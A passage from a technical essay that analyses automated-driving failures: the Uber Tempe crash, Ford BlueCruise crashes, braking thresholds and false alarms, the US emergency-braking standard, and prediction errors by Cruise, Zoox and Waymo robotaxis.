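The planners with 64 futures scored at most 1.6 points higher than the one with a single future in the 1,118 regular scenes, but 7 to 17 points higher in the 272 hard scenes. This is consistent with the van example, since extra futures matter only where they could change the decision. But the planners also differ in other ways, so the sampled futures may not account for the whole gain. Diffusion Planner, a neural network with an added refinement step, reached 78.9 and 82.0 in the hard scenes without searching over sampled futures.

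The QMDP assumption caused no measurable loss in this test, where the QMDP planner scored slightly higher than HyP-DESPOT. But two features of the test favor QMDP. Its planner searched about 155 times as many branches per millisecond, which could easily hide a small loss from the assumption. The simulator also supplies the exact positions and speeds of the other road users, so the car seldom has a reason to seek a better view. A fairer test would include streets where something is hidden behind a parked van and where waiting carries a smaller penalty than looking.

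## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report reconstructs what the car detected, predicted and did in the last ten seconds before impact. Readers can use it to work out which design choices delayed the car's response the most, and whether slow computing was among the causes.

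### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. It was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, under street lighting. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left toward the car's lane, where there was no crosswalk.

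The software tracked each object and gave it one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The label usually determined the object's assumed goal. For example, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

Two rules undermined this method. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

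| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
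| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system could have predicted the danger from her earlier positions. She was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the lane next to the car's, about 20 feet from the curb based on the lane widths, so she was moving at roughly 6 feet per second, a brisk walk. If she continued in a straight line, she would be about 42 feet from the curb at impact, well inside the car's lane. These positions are approximate, but the lane is more than 13 feet wide, so the prediction did not need to be precise.

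Keeping the history might not have been enough. When the label stayed the same for two readings in a row, the software had a little history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would move along the next lane, because it assumed that was the goal of a vehicle or bicycle there. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labeling them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

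About 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. The plan assumed she would stand still, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 s later the plan no longer worked.

The NTSB report is ambiguous about whether the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, but its analysis concludes that the software could do so and lacked only the assumption that they might cross. Some press accounts got this wrong, including IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which reported that the software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk.

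### The emergency rules

Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², about 70% of what the Volvo's brakes could achieve on a good surface. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes would take 1.4 s to reach the 7 m/s² limit.

If avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

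If the hazard was still there afterward and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If the collision could not be prevented that way, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but it would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

These rules worked badly together. By definition, braking within the limits could not resolve an emergency. After another second at 43 mph, the car would be about 19 m closer to the obstacle. Hard braking could then prevent the collision only if the obstacle had moved away or the software had changed its estimate. If the obstacle was real and stayed in the way, the rules led to a gradual slowdown at best.

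In Tempe, suppression began 1.2 s before impact and ended with 0.2 s left, when the car was less than 4 m from Herzberg. The alert then sounded. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### What different rules would have changed

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began. The table below uses this distance to estimate the impact speed under different rules. The estimates assume that Herzberg would still have been in the way, that the software and brakes would have responded without delay, and that braking started from zero.

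| Rules | Braking starts (s before impact) | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | No hard braking | 39 mph |
| Hard braking allowed to soften a crash | 0.2 | About 39 mph |
| Same, without action suppression | 1.2 | About 35 mph |
| Same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 1.2 | About 23 mph |
| Same, with no jerk limit | 1.2 | About 17 mph |
| Crossing predicted early, steady braking at 3 m/s² | 3.9 | Car stops |

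Removing a single emergency rule would have achieved little. Without action suppression, the car would have begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier, but the rule against softening a crash would still have prevented hard braking. If Uber had removed only that second rule, braking would have started too late to matter. Even with both rules removed, the jerk limit would have kept the impact at about 35 mph, with 81% of the actual impact's energy, compared with about a fifth at 17 mph.

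The 35 mph estimate is slightly high because the car was already slowing gently for a planned right turn. Adding to that deceleration would have reduced the impact speed by a few more miles per hour.

The other late-braking estimates are optimistic because they assume an instant response. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on this stretch of road. Full braking 1.2 s before impact would have stopped the car in about 21 m, just short of Herzberg. With a delay of only 0.2 s, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had earlier advised Uber's self-driving division, argues in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* that a gentle impact would have required an instant decision and instant braking, which the car could not deliver.

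Slowing down also gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way. In the 17 mph case, the car would have arrived about 0.4 s later, and Herzberg would have walked about 0.7 m farther. The damage to the car was centered slightly toward the passenger side, the side she was walking toward, so she might have been almost clear of it.

Braking early would have needed much less force. The car was 243 feet (74 m) away 3.9 s before impact. Steady braking at 3 m/s², about a third of what the brakes could do, would have stopped it in 67 m. The remaining 7 m would have given the software and brakes only about 0.35 s to respond, and the jerk limit would have used up most of that. At 4 m/s², the car would have stopped in 58 m even with the jerk limit, leaving about 0.8 s for the software and brakes to respond.

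The car could still have stopped within Uber's own limits until about 2.2 s before impact, when it was roughly 42 m away. By then it had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds. A correct prediction at any point in that time could have prevented the crash, even with the emergency rules unchanged. Path prediction therefore mattered more than any other choice in Uber's own software. The lost history and the goals attached to each label both contributed, but the record does not show how much each would have mattered alone.

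Uber also disabled a simpler safeguard during automated driving: the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It did so because the system's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brake module could not prioritize between commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated how this system would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked at 1.4 s. In 17 cases the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's rated limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90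 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which makes Volvo's result more believable.

### Was the computer too slow?

The car braked too late, but not necessarily because its computers were too slow. The software had 4.4 seconds between first detecting Herzberg and recognizing an emergency. Entries in the NTSB record suggest it updated its plan about ten times a second, which would give it more than 40 chances to correct its prediction.

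Uber designed action suppression to delay the car's response. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber did this because false alarms might make the car perform "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". METRO Magazine had earlier reported a similar explanation in its account of the preliminary findings, writing that the company wanted to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior". The software used part of the one-second delay to check the hazard and calculate another path, so computing time had some relevance, but checks that normally fit into a tenth of a second would not need a full second.

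The NTSB does not attribute the lost tracking history to a lack of computing time either, and the history was probably too small for that to be the cause. At ten updates a second, 5.6 s of positions is 56 pairs of coordinates. The software already used such histories for objects whose labels stayed the same. It could have kept them when a label changed by attaching them to the object instead of the label, without the heavier computation of multiple-hypothesis tracking. The loss therefore looks more like a problem with how the programs passed on information than a response to a deadline, although the investigators did not examine why Uber designed the software this way.

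There is some evidence on the other side. ITS International's *Uber seeks to resume AV trials nearly eight months after Arizona fatality* reports that Uber's cars later had lower latency so that they could detect objects sooner and react faster. In *Uber declares itself devoted to safety*, Templeton lists perception latency among the flaws Uber said it wanted to fix. Uber clearly thought its system should be faster, but these statements do not show that delay caused the crash.

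Recognizing the emergency 0.2 s sooner would have made almost no difference, because the car's rules would still have suppressed braking until 0.4 s before impact. If the rules had let the car brake immediately at 7 m/s², the same 0.2 s would have cut the impact speed from about 17 to 8 mph. Latency therefore matters a lot for a car that can brake hard at the last moment.

It is harder to judge whether limited computing time contributed to the wrong labels. A larger neural network might have recognized a person with a bicycle but taken longer to run. Uber later replayed the crash using a September 2018 version of its software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 s before impact, so the sensors had captured enough information to recognize her. But neither NTSB document gives the running times of the two versions, so they do not rule out that a time limit constrained the original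 classifier.

Press reports also pointed to false alarms. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report in The Information, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cites Timothy Lee of Ars Technica, who explained that sudden stops make a ride less comfortable and that Uber was hurrying to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year.

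This fits Uber's explanation for action suppression, but it does not explain the first four seconds. During that time, the software kept detecting Herzberg and did not treat her as a false alarm, but it predicted the wrong path for her. By the time the rule meant to prevent false alarms took effect, it was too late to stop gently.

### Probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up about 1 s before it.

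The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and start responding. In a police test on the same road at night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 s needed to stop from the time available. This method is cautious because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact.

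The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

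Uber's design relied on an alert operator in the situations where the software held back. Yet a few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical system-safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

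In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to treating the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that dozens of uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind. The investigators' finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation supports much of his criticism. But watching a television show, which Uber's rules prohibited, is different from letting attention drift. Both the operator and the company could have prevented the crash.

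### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made several changes to the software:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it could brake hard to make a crash less severe.
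- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on how to choose between competing brake commands. Each car carried two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department and began introducing a formal safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired the division.

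In Uber's replay of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that better software could have used the same sensor data to prevent the crash. But the new version combined many changes, so the replay does not show which were necessary. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew about.

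After removing action suppression, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the result does not show how often Uber's car would have braked unnecessarily at its earlier speed.

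## Ignoring doubtful obstacles to avoid false alarms

Uber's action suppression held back the brakes while the software checked that a hazard was real. Driver assistance in ordinary cars involves a similar compromise, because software that brakes for every doubtful detection will often brake when nothing is there. Whether ignoring such a detection is reasonable depends on how likely it is to be a real obstacle and how much worse a collision is than a needless stop.

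### When braking pays

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, C_false the loss from braking for nothing, and C_miss the extra loss from failing to brake for a real obstacle. Driving on then has an expected loss of p × C_miss, and braking has one of (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is the better choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

For the pale shape on the dark road, where the loss from a collision was 980 greater than the loss from a hard stop, this gives 20 / (20 + 980), the 2% threshold used earlier.

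The probability p can be much lower than a detector's accuracy suggests. A car on a highway constantly receives radar returns from stationary things such as signs, bridges and barriers, and hardly any of them are in its way. Suppose, using invented figures, that one stationary return in 100,000 comes from a real obstacle, and that the detector flags 99% of those returns and 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million returns, 100 come from real obstacles. The detector flags 99 of these, along with about 10,000 harmless returns, so only about 1% of the returns it flags come from real obstacles.

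If a missed obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the braking threshold is about 0.1% and the car should brake. If it is only 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2% and the car should drive on. Two engineers with the same detector could correctly reach opposite conclusions because they weigh the two errors differently.

A car can also ease off the accelerator. Suppose this results in a loss of 0.05 if nothing is there. If the obstacle is real, easing off reduces the loss from 50 to 20, because the car is moving more slowly and has more time to take another sensor reading.

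| Action | Loss if nothing is there | Loss if the obstacle is real | Expected loss for a flagged return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 50 | 0.49 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ease off | 0.05 | 20 | 0.25 |

With these costs, easing off is best when the probability that the obstacle is real is between about 0.2% and 4.5%. The planner can choose to ease off only if it receives that probability. If it receives only a flag, the engineers must pick one response for every flag, and since 99 out of 100 flags are false, they may well decide to ignore them all.

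### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise is a partial automation system. It steers the car and uses adaptive cruise control to hold a set speed and slow down behind slower traffic, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes hard when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. On February 24, a Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, probably with its hazard lights flashing. Eight days later, the other Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate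 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra, pushing the Elantra into a Toyota Prius that had apparently broken down. In both cases, another driver had just swerved around the stopped vehicle. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked in either crash.

Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for any vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. Hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver could take both hands off the wheel while the cruise control ignored vehicles that were already stopped. Ford's owner's manual says the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph rule.

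Emergency braking for vehicles had no such speed limit, but it required a confidence level of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, from the software that combines radar and camera data. The Ford in Philadelphia recorded that software's output for the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving, 71 m away | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
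| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m away | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m away | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the one that had swerved. The camera software never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar alone detected the Elantra at 0.4 s. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 s, too late for anyone to react.

By then, a lower braking threshold would have made little difference. Elsewhere in the report, the NTSB assumes that such a car can brake at 1 g after a 0.2 s delay. On that assumption, a braking command 0.4 s before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 66 mph. A command at 1.0 s would have reduced it to about 50 mph, and one at 2.0 s would have stopped the car about 6 m short of the Elantra.

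Removing the 65 mph rule would not have helped in those two seconds either, unless the software had detected the Elantra sooner. But the software tracked many objects and recorded only the one it classified as the vehicle ahead in the Ford's lane, so earlier weak radar returns from the Elantra could have gone unrecorded. The Ford in San Antonio recorded less, so it is harder to tell what its sensors detected.

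### Why Ford waited for more certainty

Ford told the investigators that it had limited the cruise control because of false alarms. The sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly for one of these endangers surrounding traffic. A faster car has to detect obstacles from farther away, where such mistakes are more likely. Ford said it tries to balance false detections against the unnecessary braking they cause, and believes the rest of the industry does the same.

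The condition that the object has never moved makes sense given base rates, since bridges do not move and an object that was moving a moment ago is much more likely to be a vehicle. But above 65 mph the rule applies however confident the sensors are, so the cruise control responds the same way to a stationary object that is 90% likely to be a car as to one that is almost certainly a sign. Ford's stated reasons include no error rates or estimates of the consequences of errors, so outsiders cannot check whether 65 mph is a sensible cutoff.

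The NTSB's analysis of false alarms focuses on emergency braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but reflections from fixed structures can look like obstacles. Manufacturers may therefore program cars to delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary vehicle. The investigators think this probably happened in Philadelphia. They also note that the collision warning needed less certainty than the brakes, which fits the formula because a needless beep has a much lower C_false than a needless emergency stop.

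Requiring a second sensor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 1% of the returns a car's radar flags are real obstacles. In daylight, the camera confirms 90% of real obstacles and 1% of harmless objects, and its errors are independent of the radar's. The camera's agreement then raises the probability that a flagged return is a real obstacle from 1% to about 48%. But if the camera confirms only 30% of real obstacles at night, a car that brakes only when both sensors agree will ignore 70% of the real obstacles its radar flags.

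The camera's failure to confirm an obstacle is also weaker evidence at night. In daylight it lowers the probability of an obstacle from 1% to 0.1%, but at night only to 0.7%. Software that combined the two sensors by Bayes' rule would account for this difference, whereas a fixed rule that both sensors must agree would not.

Other drivers' behavior is evidence too. The NTSB describes the swerve ahead of the Ford in Philadelphia as a significant cue to a hazard. If a sudden swerve is 50 times as likely when something is blocking the lane, seeing one raises the probability of an obstacle from 1% to about 33%. The calculation is simple, but the software first has to recognize the swerve and link it to the doubtful return.

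### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the road, possibly because its driver was impaired by alcohol.

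In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment. The contributing factors were her speed, 27 mph above the limit, and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed-limiting system. Drivers could leave that system off or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, to allow less speeding, and to detect distracted drivers better. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. The other three recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and concern crash notification, data recording and driver monitoring.

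None of the six recommendations calls for Ford to drop the 65 mph rule or brake on weaker evidence. Lower speeds would still reduce the problem. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Ford in Philadelphia would have been more likely to warn its driver earlier or make the crash less severe. It based this on the model's results in existing tests with stopped vehicles, which are run at speeds up to about 50 mph.

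### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The NTSB had already investigated Teslas that hit stationary objects while using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. In January 2018, a Model S in Culver City, California, was following another vehicle, which changed lanes and revealed a parked fire truck. The Tesla sped up and hit the truck at about 31 mph. As in Philadelphia, the obstacle came into view late, but the Tesla was going less than half as fast. This kind of failure can therefore happen below highway speed, although highway speed makes it more likely.

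Two months later, a Model X in Mountain View, California, hit a crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect that type of barrier. Lowering the braking threshold cannot help if the software has no category for the obstacle.

The NTSB points out that Ford had better safeguards than those Teslas. Tesla judged drivers' attention by the force they applied to the steering wheel and relied on them to use Autopilot only on suitable roads. Ford monitored drivers' eyes with a camera and restricted hands-free driving to approved highways. Even with Ford's safeguards, both the driver and the software missed a stopped car.

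### Braking for nothing

Needless braking also leads to official safety investigations. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update that could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. According to its recall notice, a communication error between two onboard chips made some of the neural networks run less consistently than others. The cars could then misjudge other vehicles' speeds and warn or brake needlessly.

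In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The number of complaints is only a rough indication of how often the cars braked unexpectedly, because many drivers never file a complaint and some complaints are mistaken.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) states that there is too little data to estimate how often false alarms occur. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how much harm a given threshold causes. A needless stop that ends safely may leave no public record, whereas a collision with a stopped vehicle leaves wreckage and recorded data.

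### The dispute over US braking rules

Automatic emergency braking is already standard on nearly all new cars in the United States, and the dispute is over how well it has to work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit emergency braking to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

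In May 2024, NHTSA issued Standard 127, which requires emergency braking to operate at speeds of up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests at lower speeds, the car must avoid any contact. Carmakers objected that this would cause more false alarms. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, presented a simulation in which a car had to react within 0.35 s to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. The group argued that a human driver behind the car could not react that fast and would hit it.

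NHTSA replied that the carmakers had given no evidence that false alarms would increase. Its own assumption that they would stay at the current rate is also unproven. But the agency estimates the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs. Even at the lower figure, extra false alarms would have to cancel out about 94% of the benefits before the rule did more harm than good.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to about 6 mph in the tests. NHTSA calculated that for pedestrians this would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year, a loss worth $179 million. It had no comparable figure for the false alarms the change might prevent.

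The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* is less demanding than one might expect from the 90 mph figure. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle from up to 50 mph without the driver braking. In other tests, at 43 to 62 mph, the driver also brakes one second after the warning. At higher speeds the system must operate, but no test measures how much it slows the car.

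The NTSB concluded that the standard addresses the circumstances of both Ford crashes, and said the standard's performance requirements apply at night. But the tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight, so a car could pass them and still fail to recognize an unlit car in the dark at 72 mph.

Any braking before impact would still help. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

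The standard does little to limit false alarms. It includes two false-alarm tests, in which automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. One uses a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadwork. No test takes place under a bridge or an overhead sign, so a car that braked for every bridge could pass every test. NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls to deal with such cars, because the situations that cause false alarms vary too much for a fixed set of tests.

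The standard is due to apply from September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release from November 24, 2026, announced a proposal to move the date to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is not yet final. Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

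A legal challenge to the standard was on hold in April 2026, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A separate rule for heavy trucks was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

### What faster computers would fix

A faster computer running the same detector would produce the same 1% estimate slightly sooner. At 72 mph, saving 50 ms lets the car react 1.6 m earlier. Processing more frames would not remove the doubt either, because a bridge reflects radar in every scan.

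Extra computing power might help if it let the car run a better detector. A camera image saved one second before the Philadelphia crash shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, so the camera had captured some useful information. But the NTSB did not examine how well such systems detect stationary vehicles at night and at highway speed, and it did not attribute the crash to a slow processor in its findings. Tesla's 2021 recall is a clearer example of a timing problem, though the remedy was to make the networks run consistently, which does not necessarily require a faster chip.

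Better sensors and detectors would make the threshold easier to choose. If the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged only 0.001% of harmless returns, a flagged return would be real about half the time, and the car should brake under either cost ratio. NHTSA cites IIHS tests at 43.5 mph in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year. Such progress need not be expensive, since one car that avoided contact in nearly all of NHTSA's own tests cost less than the market average. The 2025 results show that high speeds and darkness remain harder.

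When the sensor data remain ambiguous, the designer must still decide how the car responds. Ford could have the cruise control ease off for an uncertain obstacle, or limit hands-free driving to 65 mph, below which the cruise control can respond to stopped vehicles. A slower car also has more time to gather evidence before it must brake. Braking gently at 3 m/s², a car needs about 168 m to stop from 71 mph, slightly more than the roughly 160 m at which the Elantra would have been visible on a clear road. From 45 mph, the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, the stopping distance is less than half as long.

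## Driverless taxis: wrong predictions and hidden hazards

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. In most of the known failures, the software detected the other vehicle or person but predicted the wrong movement, whereas the Fords' cruise control could ignore other road users.

Much of the public evidence comes from recall filings. When a company finds a safety defect in its driving software, it reports the defect to NHTSA, even if it has already updated every car. The companies write these reports themselves, usually in a few pages, and tend to stress how rare the circumstances were. The reports describe what the software got wrong but seldom explain how the error arose.

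### Guessing what another driver will do

On June 3, 2022, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency program called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, stopping the Cruise car partway through its turn. The other car went straight on and hit its right rear side. Shepardson (2022) reports that the crash injured two people.

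The lane was good evidence for a right turn, but the speed was evidence against it. At a corner with a radius of 12 m, a car on a dry road can't turn at much more than 20 mph, so a driver doing 40 mph would first have to brake hard for about 17 m. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lane alone makes a right turn 95% likely, and that such a high speed near the junction is 20 times as likely if the driver is going straight as if they are turning right. The probability of a right turn then falls to 49%. Cruise's filing gives no distances, so it is unclear how long before the crash the speed became informative.

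Even at 49%, braking might have been the right choice, because a front-end collision is usually worse than a hit to the rear side. Cruise wrote that the software had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. That choice could have followed soundly from a poor probability estimate. The filing doesn't show whether the planner gave the straight path a low weight or none.

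Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns until it updated the software in July. It concluded that the new version, which made better predictions, would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. It also pointed out that this was the only such incident in 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With only one event, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million.

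Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar failure in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A car was edging out of a driveway toward the lane of an empty Zoox taxi. The taxi slowed and steered right, according to Claims Journal (2025). That would have made sense if the car had kept going, but the car stopped to give way, and the two collided without injuring anyone. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out.

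Drivers who creep forward are often waiting for a gap, so the creeping suggested the car might stop. A planner that gave real weight to both outcomes could have searched for a maneuver that was safe in either case, such as braking earlier.

Zoox found that the failure occurred only above 40 mph but did not explain why. Stopping distance is probably a factor. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 32 m to stop from 40 mph and 15 m from 25 mph. The faster car has to act on its prediction sooner, when the other driver's intention is less clear. Zoox kept its driverless cars off faster roads until it updated the fleet, nine days after the crash. It did not disclose whether the new software makes more accurate predictions or just less confident ones.

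### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has a flexible joint in the middle. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear half then hid the front half, and the bus began to slow. The software kept predicting that the hidden front half was moving forward and that the rear half would follow it, so the car braked too late.

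The rear half was still in view, and because the two halves are joined, its speed was strong evidence of the front half's speed. Suppose the software predicts that the front half is moving at 5 m/s, but the standard deviation has grown to 2 m/s because the sensors can no longer measure that half. The rear half's measured speed is 2 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. A Kalman filter that treated these as two estimates of the same speed would give almost all the weight to the new measurement and estimate about 2.1 m/s. Cruise's software gave too much weight to the old information, whereas Uber's software in Tempe discarded old positions that were still useful.

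The faulty feature had been in use since January. Cruise updated all 300 cars two days after the crash and concluded that the scenario would not recur, but it did not describe the change.

Two robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was driving straight ahead in the center turn lane and pulling the pickup backward, at an angle that left it partly in the next lane. A Waymo in that lane came up behind the pickup and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo hit the pickup several minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

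Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo did not publish the predicted path. The prediction may have relied on the assumption that a vehicle moves in the direction it points, or that a towed vehicle soon straightens out. Every scan that showed the pickup still at the same angle was evidence against both assumptions.

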